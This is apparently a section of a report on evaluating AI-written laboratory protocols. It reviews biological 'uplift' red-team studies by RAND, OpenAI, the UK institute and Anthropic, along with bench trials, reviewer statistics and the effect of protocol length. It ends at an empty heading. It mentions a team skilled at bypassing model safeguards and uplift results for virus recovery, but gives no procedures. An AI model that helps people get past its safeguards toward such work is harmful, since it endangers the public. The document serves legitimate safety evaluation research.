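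Subject experts may overlook hazards in procedures they know well. A wrong wavelength spoils every run, so experts get plenty of practice at recognising it, but a dangerous step usually causes no accident. If a step starts a fire once in every 100 runs, a chemist who has done it 50 times has a 61% chance of never having seen a fire (0.99⁵⁰). After *n* runs without an accident, the risk per run could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 3% after 100 runs. Experience without accidents is therefore weak evidence that a step is safe, though this calculation doesn't measure how often experts are too easily reassured by it.

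Experts may also miss hazards because they focus on the result. A scientist who wants the data has a reason to follow each step up to the measurement, but may pay less attention to waste disposal, which comes afterwards. This explanation is plausible, but the human scores in LabSafety Bench and LABSHIELD can't be used to test it, because the people taking those tests weren't reviewing the science at the same time.

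A reviewer's experience can also come from the wrong scale. If a reaction gives off heat, a flask of the same shape but 1,000 times the volume produces about 1,000 times as much heat and has only 100 times the surface to lose it through, so each square centimetre has to carry away ten times as much. A model that multiplies every quantity by 1,000 will produce a consistent protocol, and a chemist who has safely run the small version many times, with no trouble keeping it cool, may approve it. The reviewer needs to ask how the larger reaction will be cooled.

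In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, the limits on safe settings are specific to the instrument, so a reviewer who knows the reaction but not the reactor could approve a dangerous temperature or pressure. Other hazards, such as a cracked flask or a blocked fume hood, don't appear in the protocol at all. Sun and colleagues found that close-up pictures from the robot's wrists were more useful than distant views for judging detailed hazards, and that low-resolution pictures often hid small but critical details. A reviewer who reads only the protocol has no pictures, so someone has to check the bench as well.

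None of these tests compares subject experts with safety officers, or has the same people look for hazards and scientific flaws in the same protocols. The 65.5% in LabSafety Bench and the experts' 79% on ProtocolQA, the multiple-choice test of planted errors, come from different people answering different questions, so they can't show that reviewers are worse at spotting hazards. A direct test would plant both hazards and scientific flaws in the same protocols and give them to both subject experts and safety officers.

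Until someone has compared chemists with safety officers as reviewers, a laboratory can still benefit from using both. In an invented example, half of the hazards involve the chemistry and half involve ventilation, storage or waste. A chemist finds 90% of the chemical hazards and 40% of the others, while a safety officer finds 30% and 90%. Overall, the chemist finds 65% of the hazards and the officer 60%. If they work independently, together they find about 94%, compared with about 82% for two such chemists. The pair would lose much of this advantage if the chemist left the hazards to the officer and the officer assumed that a chemist would have noticed anything wrong with the reagents.

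## Expert ratings of feasibility in biological red-team studies

Researchers studying whether language models make biological attacks easier to plan can't carry out the plans, so they ask experts to judge them. In the usual design, one group has the internet and another has the internet plus a model. Both groups write plans for the same dangerous task, and experts who don't know which group wrote each plan rate whether it would work. Researchers call the improvement that comes with the model "uplift". These studies are a form of red-teaming, in which people play an adversary to find out what a real one could do.

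The experts read these plans much as a reviewer reads a protocol. If they overlook a fatal error, they overestimate how dangerous the plan is, whereas the same oversight in a protocol review lets a bad experiment go ahead.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* reports that models rapidly approached perfect scores on most of the published multiple-choice tests in this area, so these simpler tests are no longer informative. Written plans are harder to score, but they can better distinguish strong models from weak ones.

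### RAND's study of attack plans

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a study by the American research organisation RAND. The study used models from the summer of 2023, so the result is now of historical interest, but the scoring is unusually well documented. Forty-five researchers worked in 15 teams of three. The main comparison included 12 teams, with three assigned to each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a model. Teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member.

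Four biologists rated the plans' biological feasibility and four security experts rated their operational feasibility, both on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). A plan's viability was the geometric mean of its two scores (the square root of their product). An attack needs both parts to work, so a plan with a 5 and a 1 has a viability of only 2.2, while a plan with two scores of 3 has a viability of 3.

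Plans from the teams with a model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for the internet-only teams. Chance alone would often produce a difference as large as this one (−0.22, *p* = 0.64). The 12 published team scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about −1.2 to +0.8. The study therefore gives fair evidence that those models didn't provide a large benefit, but it hardly rules out a modest one. Mouton and colleagues say they could have detected a difference of about one point, and that detecting 0.22 would take ten times as many teams. It would take about 20 times as many under the usual rule that halving the detectable difference requires four times the sample.

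A team's members seemed to affect its score more than the model did. Two extra teams with a model but little knowledge of biology scored 2.12 and 1.25. Another extra team, skilled at bypassing models' safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15, but it relied mainly on published papers rather than the model.

The top-scoring plan was also judged differently from the other 14. For those, the judges scored alone and then met for two days. Whoever had given a plan the lowest score explained why, followed by whoever had given the highest, and after further discussion everyone scored again. This process lowered scores by more than half a point on average, over twice the difference between the main groups. The top-scoring team finished late, so only four judges scored its plan, and they didn't go through the discussion. A half-point reduction would bring its score of 5.24 below another team's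 5.11.

Mouton and colleagues report that the judges generally agreed from the start, but give no measure of agreement such as the intraclass correlation. In describing the scoring, they also don't say whether the judges knew which teams had a model. One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to searching the web, so the study partly measured that model's safeguards. No plan reached 7, the lowest score RAND classed as satisfactory.

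### OpenAI's study of shorter tasks

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 100 individuals instead of teams. Fifty had a PhD in biology and professional laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The experts in that half had a version that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students had the ordinary one. Participants completed five written tasks, each taking about 20 to 30 minutes.

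An expert from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, graded the answers from 1 to 10 using a detailed rubric. The accuracy score measured whether an answer included every key step, and the completeness score measured whether it also included the tacit knowledge needed to carry out those steps. A second expert confirmed the scores, and a language model also checked them. The human graders didn't know who had used GPT-4. Because the second expert was confirming existing scores, the study can't show how much two experts grading independently would have differed.

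| Average gain with GPT-4, in points out of 10 | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Students | 0.25 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, which guards against false positives when researchers test many differences at once. OpenAI says the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only comparison. With 25 people in each group, the study could detect only very large effects.

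OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 for accuracy, which it chose as a threshold for concern. On almost every task, more people reached it with GPT-4 than without, but again the differences weren't significant. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Matthew Walsh (2024) argued that neither the RAND report nor another study of the time was conclusive, and that both were most useful for designing better studies.

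### The UK institute's viral-recovery result

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reports a much larger effect. People without a scientific background wrote protocols for viral recovery, a laboratory procedure for obtaining live virus. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

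Odds are the number of passes divided by the number of failures, so an odds ratio of 4.7 doesn't mean that people with a model are almost five times as likely to pass. The increase in their chance of passing depends on the share of people who pass without a model, which the institute doesn't give alongside the result.

| Share who pass with the internet alone | Share who pass with a model, if the odds ratio is 4.7 | Times as likely to pass |
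|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 |
| 30% | 67% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

So "almost five times as likely" is about right only if hardly anyone succeeds without a model. The effect is substantial in all of these cases, and the lower end of the confidence interval is well above 1, the value for no effect.

In a separate test, the institute had models write protocols and a machine grader score them, as in Long-Form Tasks. A score below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing. Models first wrote feasible protocols by this standard in late 2024. The institute then had "select protocols" carried out in a laboratory to check the scores. Its account doesn't mention any laboratory work on the protocols the non-experts wrote. The laboratory results support the rubric, but they don't show that a non-expert could have done the bench work or that the non-experts'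 own protocols would have succeeded.

### Expert-rated trials in system cards

Developers publish some of these trials in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Such trials are uncommon. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed one for Anthropic and none for the six other developers it compared. In the Anthropic trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric.

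In April 2026, Anthropic reported a more detailed trial in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus. The rubric had 96 points and listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Group | Number of people | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
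| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |

Anthropic also had an internet-only group of six and reports that the Mythos Preview protocols were significantly better than that group's. The comparison between models is less reliable. People using Opus 4.5 had one fewer critical failure on average than people using its successor, Opus 4.6, but the older model is unlikely to have been better at biology. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, and with ten people per group, a few strong or weak participants could also move the average by that much.

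The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, so by the rubric's standard none of the protocols written with it would have worked. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 failures out of 18 would be notable. Even at that average, only about 15% of protocols would have no critical failures if the failures were independent (0.9¹⁸ = 0.15).

In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write broader plans, and several outside experts evaluated each plan. The experts judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. "Uplifted" refers to their opinion of how much the model had contributed, which is weaker evidence than a difference between people with and without the model.

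Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to develop plans with the model. They rated its help from 0 to 4 and the plan's feasibility from 0 to 3. The median rating for help was 2, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists rated its help 3, and nobody rated it 4. Most experts thought their plan had only narrow gaps. But they were partly rating their own work, so these scores aren't comparable with a blinded grader's.

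The small number of experts also worries outside readers. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), which examines the chemical and biological assessment of a later model, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of the company's higher risk threshold. But it objects that the decision relies too heavily on subjective judgements from what may be fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

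### What a feasibility rating measures

Whether a plan is feasible depends on who will carry it out. The highest level on Anthropic's feasibility scale describes a plan that a "motivated expert could execute without significant modifications". The same plan might be useless to a beginner who has never kept cells alive. Non-experts who write a protocol that passes have shown that they can produce the document, but judging whether they could use it requires a separate assessment of their practical skills and equipment.

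Raters may also penalise a protocol for omitting a detail that a skilled person would supply. OpenAI designed its completeness score to do this, awarding points for writing down tacit knowledge. OpenAI notes that models tend to produce long answers, while people searching the web don't always record details they have found and consider important. Some of the 0.82-point gain among experts may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than more knowledge. The experts in Long-Form Tasks also marked down plans that didn't name the vector.

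Graders can also make the opposite mistake and credit a fluent detail that is wrong. Anthropic's experts complained that the model stated speculative predictions with the same confidence as established protocol steps. Several found it most helpful in the areas where they knew least, but one cautioned that people may simply be worse at recognising errors outside their own field. Graders face the same difficulty when a plan covers several specialities. Even when checking single protocols, experts who were not given answer options found only about 40% of planted errors. A rubric that lists 18 failures should help graders find those failures, but not others.

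If harsh graders take one point off every plan, the average scores of the groups with and without a model both fall by a point, and the difference between them stays the same. But if graders give an extra half-point for confident, detailed prose, the group with a model gains more, and the results show uplift even if the plans are equally likely to work. Hiding who had the model doesn't remove this bias, because graders still see the prose. The blinding may also fail, since a grader who has read a few dozen answers can probably guess which ones the model helped to write.

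### How a pass mark changes the result

A pass mark makes a rating easier to act on, but it can turn a small difference in scores into a large ratio. Here are invented scores out of 10 for two groups of ten people:

- internet only: 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 6 (average 3.9)
- internet and a model: 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 (average 4.5)

The averages differ by 0.6 points. How large the uplift looks depends on where the pass mark falls.

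| Pass mark | Pass with the internet only | Pass with a model | Times as likely | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 | 1 |

Someone could truthfully report that the model tripled the chance of writing a feasible plan if the pass mark were 5, but it made no difference to that chance with a pass mark of 6. A grader who took one point off every plan would have the same effect as raising the pass mark from 5 to 6. The tripling would disappear, but the averages would still be 0.6 apart because the deduction cancels out when they are compared.

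A very high pass mark can also produce a large ratio between two tiny success rates. If the critical failures in Anthropic's trial were independent and equally common, a person averaging 4.3 critical failures would write a protocol with none about 0.73% of the time, and a person averaging 6.6 would do so about 0.027% of the time. The first person is 27 times as likely to succeed, but both would almost always fail. Nobody in the actual trial came close to a flawless protocol, so counting flawless protocols would have shown no difference between the models.

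The UK institute's odds ratio of 4.7 still reflects a real difference between the groups. If scores in both groups follow a logistic distribution, a common bell-shaped curve, the ratio corresponds to averages about 0.85 standard deviations apart, which most researchers would call a large effect. The pass mark of 5 on the institute's ten-point rubric also matters because a protocol that lacks an essential component is worse than one that has them all, while the step from 6 to 7 may not reflect as meaningful a difference. The ratio is informative to the extent that protocols start to work at the pass mark, which laboratory checks of protocols on both sides of it could establish.

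### Early warning or poor estimate of ability

OpenAI described its study as a step towards a "tripwire", a result that would prompt a developer to take more care and test further. For that purpose, the ratings have to rise when models become more useful, but they don't have to predict laboratory success precisely. A developer can watch for a rise by keeping the task, rubric and graders the same from one model to the next. OpenAI also argues that overlooking a dangerous model could do far more harm than a false alarm, whereas ordinary significance tests mainly guard against false alarms. On this view, using imperfect expert ratings is much better than waiting for evidence that nobody should collect.

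Expert ratings can overstate or understate real ability. They overstate it when graders miss fatal errors, or when the person who wrote the protocol couldn't do the bench work. Anthropic says a large gap between protocol and execution would remain even after a perfect score. Ratings understate ability when graders fail a plan for a mistake that a competent person would notice and correct during the work. The studies' conditions can also lower scores. RAND's teams had a model that often refused to help, and a few people in OpenAI's GPT-4 groups never used the model.

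The early-warning argument is stronger for comparisons than for absolute claims. A drop from 6.6 critical failures to 4.3, with the same rubric and similar people, is decent evidence that a newer model helps people write better protocols, but much weaker evidence about what those people could make. Researchers can test that directly when the work is harmless, as they did in a 153-person laboratory trial. When the work is dangerous, they could at least have the same graders rate harmless protocols of similar difficulty, then run both those that passed and those that failed to learn how often a protocol with a score of 5 works.

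## Whether protocols approved on paper work at the bench

To find out how well reviewers' ratings predict laboratory results, researchers would need experts to rate a large set of protocols without knowing who or what wrote them. They would then run every protocol several times, including the ones the experts rated poor. The people at the bench wouldn't see the ratings, and the researchers would decide beforehand what counted as working.

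Laboratories normally run only the protocols a reviewer approved. This is sensible, but it makes it very hard to tell how good the reviewer is. A study that also ran rejected protocols would be expensive, and much of the money would go on protocols an expert had already called hopeless.

### Running only the approved protocols

Suppose reviewers approve 60 of 100 protocols, and 45 of those 60 work at the bench. Then 75% of the approvals were right. But the laboratory doesn't know how many of the 40 rejected protocols would have worked, and any estimate of the reviewers' skill depends heavily on that number.

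| | If 10 of the 40 rejected would have worked | If 30 of the 40 rejected would have worked |
|---|---|---|
| Good protocols in the whole set | 55 | 75 |
| Share of the good ones that reviewers approved | 82% (45 of 55) | 60% (45 of 75) |
| Share of the bad ones that reviewers rejected | 67% (30 of 45) | 40% (10 of 25) |
| Success rate among the rejected | 25% | 75% |

If 30 of the rejected protocols would have worked, they were as good as the approved ones, and the laboratory could have done as well by picking 60 at random. But the laboratory runs only the approved protocols, so it would see 45 successes out of 60 whether or not the review helped, and would probably credit the reviewers. Statisticians who evaluate medical tests call this problem verification bias, because doctors often confirm the diagnosis only in patients who tested positive.

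Running a random sample of the rejected protocols would help estimate how many good ones reviewers missed. If a team ran ten of the 40 and three worked, the best estimate would be 12 good protocols among the rejects, so reviewers would have recognised 45 of the 57 good ones, or 79%. With only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval would be about 63% to 94%. The sample should leave out anything a reviewer rejected as dangerous, so this method can only check judgements about whether the science works.

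Ratings on a scale have a related problem. Suppose experts' ratings have a correlation of 0.6 with success at the bench across all 100 protocols, and both follow a bell curve. If the laboratory runs only the 60 protocols with the highest ratings, the correlation among those falls to about 0.44, because leaving out the low-rated protocols narrows the range of ratings. Reviewing can therefore be fairly good even when the correlation among approved protocols is weak.

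### Protocols that people reviewed and then ran

A report on a protocol-writing system should give at least the number of protocols the team ran, the number a person changed first, and the number that worked. Without the second number, a reader can't tell whether the successes came from the model or from the scientist's changes.

The *BioPlanner* team had a scientist judge two new protocols and successfully ran one of them. One success in one attempt is consistent with a true success rate as low as 5%. The UK AI Security Institute checked its machine grader against laboratory runs of what it calls "select protocols", but it is unclear whether these included any low-scoring ones.

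The evaluation of BioMARS 2.0 is far larger, with expert-reviewed scores for 376 protocols, but Qiu and colleagues report no bench runs of those protocols. They describe this part of their work as a test of texts intended for review before laboratory use. Nobody knows yet whether the protocols with higher scores would also work more often.

The same team did run other machine-made proposals, in a separate study on growing mouse retinal tissue. Software chose ten combinations of six settings, such as the number of cells and how fast the robot dispensed liquid. The robot tested each combination on three plates. After receiving the results, the software chose ten more. Over three rounds, the average score rose from 0.435 to 0.752 and then 0.923, on a scale from 0 to 1.

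No reviewer removed unpromising combinations beforehand, so the results don't have the bias that comes from running only approved work. The software's first ten choices, which drew on published literature but not on results from this laboratory, did much worse than its later ones. This suggests that knowledge from the literature needed a lot of local correction, although the evidence comes from a single three-round run. The score is also imperfect, because it measures how closely a photograph of the tissue resembles photographs of successful cultures, and because the team based each score on whichever two of the three plates agreed best. The software was also adjusting a procedure that researchers had already fixed, which is a much smaller task than writing a protocol.

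### Research ideas before and after execution

One study in computing comes close to the ideal design. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid 43 researchers to carry out ideas that experts had rated in the team's earlier study. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had generated 24 of the ideas, and people had written the other 19. All 43 ideas were about new ways of prompting language models.

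The researchers chose topics they knew, but the team assigned the ideas within those topics at random, so nobody could pick the most promising ones. Each researcher spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the finished work. The scores below run from 1 to 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Machine ideas, before | Machine ideas, after |
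|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The machine-written ideas scored higher than the human-written ones on all four measures when they were judged on paper, but lower on all four once they had been carried out. The later gap could be due to chance when each idea counts once, but the machine-written ideas' scores fell further, and that difference is statistically significant on every measure. A funder who relied on the paper ratings would have favoured the machine-written ideas and gained nothing by it.

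The ratings were also little help in picking out the better ideas within each group. The correlation between effectiveness scores before and after execution was 0.17 for machine ideas and 0.02 for human ones. For overall scores, it was −0.09 and 0.16. But with 24 ideas, an observed correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true one of about 0.5. Ratings of ideas are also unreliable, which limits how well they can predict anything. The study found no sign that the ratings were useful predictors, but it could have missed a moderate correlation.

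Si and colleagues checked whether the changes people made while carrying out the ideas were the cause. People made about three changes per idea, whatever its source, and all concerned details such as datasets, settings and prompt wording. One machine-written idea called for a dataset that doesn't exist. Six called for people to judge the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas didn't change the conclusions.

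Before the ideas were tested, reviewers often rated them on the assumption that they would succeed, though one admitted that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". They rarely discussed the design of the experiments. Once they had results to read, they objected to missing comparisons with established methods, unsuitable measures and high computing costs. A missing comparison in this kind of research is much like a missing control in a laboratory experiment, and reviewers had almost entirely overlooked such gaps when they read the proposals. The people who carried out the ideas may have introduced some of these gaps, since they were allowed to adjust the comparisons.

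### What carries over to laboratory work

Protocol reviewers probably also tend to assume success. A biologist who reads a plan for a new assay can easily slide from "this would be useful if it worked" to "this is a good plan". Repairs to protocols probably need to be recorded too. Experienced people fixed about three details per idea without changing the main method, and a skilled technician will do the same with a protocol, sometimes without writing it down. A protocol can also call for a reagent that nobody sells, just as an idea can call for a dataset that doesn't exist.

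The drop in effectiveness scores shouldn't be read as a failure rate for protocols. In this study, an effective idea was one that beat existing methods. A laboratory experiment can follow an excellent protocol and show that the scientist's hypothesis was wrong, and the reviewer who approved it would have made no mistake. The more relevant question for sign-off is whether someone could carry out the plan at all, and here the ideas did well. The team dropped only one because it was too vague to carry out without inventing parts of the method. (Another 22 people left the study without finishing, for personal reasons.)

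Even that result is a poor guide to how protocols perform at the bench. A program that fails usually produces an error message, and the researcher can fix and rerun it within minutes, whereas a cell culture may look healthy for a week before it dies. The people in this study were also experts working on familiar topics, and they needed no manual skill or physical materials. The gap between paper and practice could be smaller in a laboratory that runs mostly routine methods and larger in one that attempts new methods with living material.

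### Novices with a model's advice

The largest bench experiment involving language models included no reviewers. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. From June to August 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Half of them, chosen at random, had only the internet, while the rest also had the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

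The participants received goals but no protocols, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks used harmless materials to represent the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling two pieces of circular DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Some of the counts below are calculated from the differences and ratios that the team published.

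| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and models (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) |
| Cell culture | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) |
| Molecular cloning | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) |
| Virus production | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, and the models made no detectable difference to it. Only nine participants succeeded, too few for the trial to detect a small difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three quarters. The differences on individual tasks weren't statistically significant either, although cell culture came close (*p* = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who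 attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models completed the cell culture task, compared with 62.5% of the others, a statistically significant difference.

A later analysis of all five tasks combined estimated that models raise the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. So the advice probably helped somewhat, mostly with getting started.

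The gain looks small beside the gains in paper exercises. In the UK institute's study, access to models multiplied the odds of writing a feasible protocol for viral recovery by 4.7. In the trial, the odds of completing the virus-production task were about 1.7 times as high with models, a difference that chance could easily explain. The tasks and participants differed, so the two ratios can't be compared closely, but the contrast fits the view that the advantage from a better document is much smaller at the bench. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones might do better.

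In a companion survey before the trial, subject specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 12% of the internet group, about nine people, and 27% of the model group, about 21 people, to complete the core tasks. Only five people in the internet group and four in the model group did. Chance could explain the first shortfall but not the second, so the forecasters mainly overestimated how much the models would help. Predicting a group's success is a different skill from judging a particular protocol, but a reviewer might make a similar mistake by assuming too readily that good instructions will lead to a good result.

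Molecular cloning was the only task on which the group with models did worse than the group without them. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended unsuitable reagents. People with models requested materials sooner, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. A molecular biologist could have caught many of these errors on paper by comparing the proposed fragments with the target sequence. A third group, whose plans an expert checked before the lab work began, would have shown how much difference the review made.

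A much smaller pilot let an expert briefly guide participants who were stuck. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States to make *E. coli* bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. None had worked in a wet laboratory. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. The work took three days, with a check at the end of each, and anyone who failed could try again.

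| | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

With five people in each group, a final difference of one person is not statistically meaningful, as Romero-Severson and colleagues note. The last row is more interesting because two of the seven people who passed the checks on all three days had no confirmed product. Those checks depended mainly on whether the bacteria grew, so a laboratory that stopped there would have counted seven successes instead of five. A team that wants to test reviewers' predictions at the bench therefore has to measure the final product, since healthy-looking bacteria are encouraging but don't confirm success.

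Both studies tested beginners who were following advice, and they show how much can go wrong between a set of instructions and a result. Nobody rated the plans beforehand, so the studies can't show how well a reviewer would have sorted good plans from bad.

### What the text cannot show

A protocol that says "pipette 10 µL" assumes that the reader can do it accurately. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had to prepare 15 dilutions of a dye to within 5% of the right concentration, with as many attempts as they liked. Of the 128 who attended almost every session, about one in six never managed it. They could have followed the protein-assay protocol perfectly, even if it had no errors, and still got the wrong concentrations. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because some techniques are easier to learn by watching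 than by reading.

The quality and quantity of materials also matter. Old dye reagent may give a weak colour, and cells that arrive in poor condition may die however good the instructions are. Hong and colleagues could give participants only small volumes of the DNA needed for virus production, so someone could have done everything right and still produced less virus than the original standard required. They lowered the amount required for success to a fifth of the original figure, in line with what their own staff could achieve, before they knew which group each participant belonged to.

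A protocol can also fail because it doesn't match the equipment in the room. In early sessions at Los Alamos, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The problem seemed to go away when the team switched to o1. A reviewer in an office would have had no reason to question the instruction. Subtler mistakes of this kind are probably common. For example, a protocol may give a centrifuge speed in revolutions per minute, which produces a different force in a machine with a larger rotor.

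Before signing off on a protocol, a reviewer can ask about some of these unknowns, such as who will do the work, whether they have done it before, which instrument they will use, and when the reagent arrived. The answers won't be in the draft, but they may determine whether the protocol works.

### What a failed run proves

When an approved protocol fails, the cause is often something other than a reviewer's oversight. At Los Alamos, six of the ten people failed on their first attempt, and three of those six passed all the daily checks on their second, with some help. A technician had already confirmed that the task worked with the same materials, so the team could at least rule out a bad batch as the usual cause.

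The arithmetic favours patience. Suppose a reviewer's approvals are right 75% of the time, a sound protocol fails in 30% of runs because of handling or materials, and a defective one fails in 95%. After one failed run, the chance that the protocol is sound is still

(0.75 × 0.30) / (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.95) ≈ 0.49

or about even. After two failures it is 23%, and after three it is 9%. This assumes that the failures are independent. If the same person uses the same faulty pipette each time, three failures are hardly more informative than one, so it makes sense to change the operator or the batch between attempts.

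Failures of this kind also make reviewers look less accurate than they are. Of the 60 approved protocols, 45 (75%) worked. If a sound protocol has a 20% chance of failing in a single run and a defective one never works, about 56 of the 60 would have been sound (45 / 0.8), and the reviewers would have been correct in about 94% of their approvals.

A written protocol can be defective even when the run succeeds. The technician may have filled in a missing incubation time from habit. A run can also go smoothly without revealing a hazard or a missing control.

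A laboratory can separate some of these causes by having the same person run a trusted protocol alongside the new one, with the same reagents and instruments. If both fail, the draft is probably not the cause. If only the new one fails, the reviewer should read it again. Asking the technician to write down every departure from the text would catch fixes that would otherwise go unrecorded and give the reviewer a list of defects to compare with the ones found on paper.

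## How review time and detection change with protocol length

No published study appears to have timed experts reviewing model-written protocols of different lengths. A model can write 60 steps almost as easily as 20, but the colleague approving the draft may have the same half-hour for either. For now, the effect of length on detection has to be inferred from arithmetic and from other fields, mainly software.

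Studies in which experts grade machine-written plans provide only indirect evidence of how long review takes. Goel and colleagues allotted 45 minutes for comparing two plans of up to 750 words each, or about 33 words a minute at the maximum length. Pencharz and colleagues expect a good answer to one of their tasks to exceed 3,000 tokens, or roughly 2,250 words. At 33 words a minute, an expert would need more than an hour to review each answer. Luo and colleagues had three experts check a machine grader's verdicts on only 18 protocols because such checking takes so much time and labour. These figures can help a laboratory budget for a review, but they don't show whether experts find a smaller share of the defects in longer plans, because none of these teams set out to vary the length.

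### A fixed half-hour

Suppose a reviewer has 30 minutes and spreads them evenly over the steps. A 20-step protocol gets 1.5 minutes per step and a 60-step protocol gets 0.5. The cost depends on how detection grows with time. One simple assumption is that every extra second on a defective step gives the reviewer the same small chance of noticing the defect. The chance of finding it within *t* minutes is then

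1 − exp(−*kt*)

where *k* sets how quickly the reviewer notices things. If the reviewer finds 60% of defects at 1.5 minutes per step, *k* is about 0.61 per minute, and the detection rate at 0.5 minutes is about 26%. The table also assumes one defect for every ten steps.

| | 20 steps | 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step | 1.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Detection rate, on the assumed curve | 60% | 26% |
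| Defects in the protocol | 2 | 6 |
| Defects found, on average | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Defects missed, on average | 0.8 | 4.4 |

The reviewer of the longer protocol reports more defects, and so seems more thorough, but misses over five times as many as the reviewer of the shorter one.

The real curve could have a different shape. Reviewers probably skim "label the tubes" and spend longer on an enzyme concentration, which would reduce the loss. A reviewer who doesn't know that an assay needs a blank won't notice that it's missing, even with unlimited time, so the curve may level off well below 100%. Reviewers may also need a minimum time to understand a step, in which case the loss at half a minute would be worse than the table suggests.

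Researchers could test the curve by planting defects in protocols of 20, 40 and 60 steps, randomly assigning reviewers to different lengths and time limits, and recording how long each step stays on the screen. If the assumption holds, each extra minute per step will cut the share of missed defects by the same proportion, about 46% in this example. The most useful comparison would be 20 steps in 30 minutes against 60 steps in 90 minutes. Both allow 1.5 minutes per step, so reviewers should find the same share of defects in each unless length itself makes detection worse.

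Longer protocols may be harder to review partly because steps can contradict each other. A protocol with *n* steps has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of steps, or 190 for 20 steps and 1,770 for 60, so tripling the length multiplies the pairs by more than nine. The dye shortage in the protein assay is even harder to catch, because the reviewer has to combine figures from three steps, and a 60-step protocol has 34,220 sets of three.

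Most pairs of steps in a protocol are unrelated, and no reviewer checks them all. If each step shares a reagent, sample or quantity with three others, a 20-step protocol has 30 pairs worth comparing and a 60-step protocol has 90, so the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the protocol's length. But the reviewer has to identify those pairs, and in a longer protocol the two steps may be pages apart.

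### Evidence from software inspections

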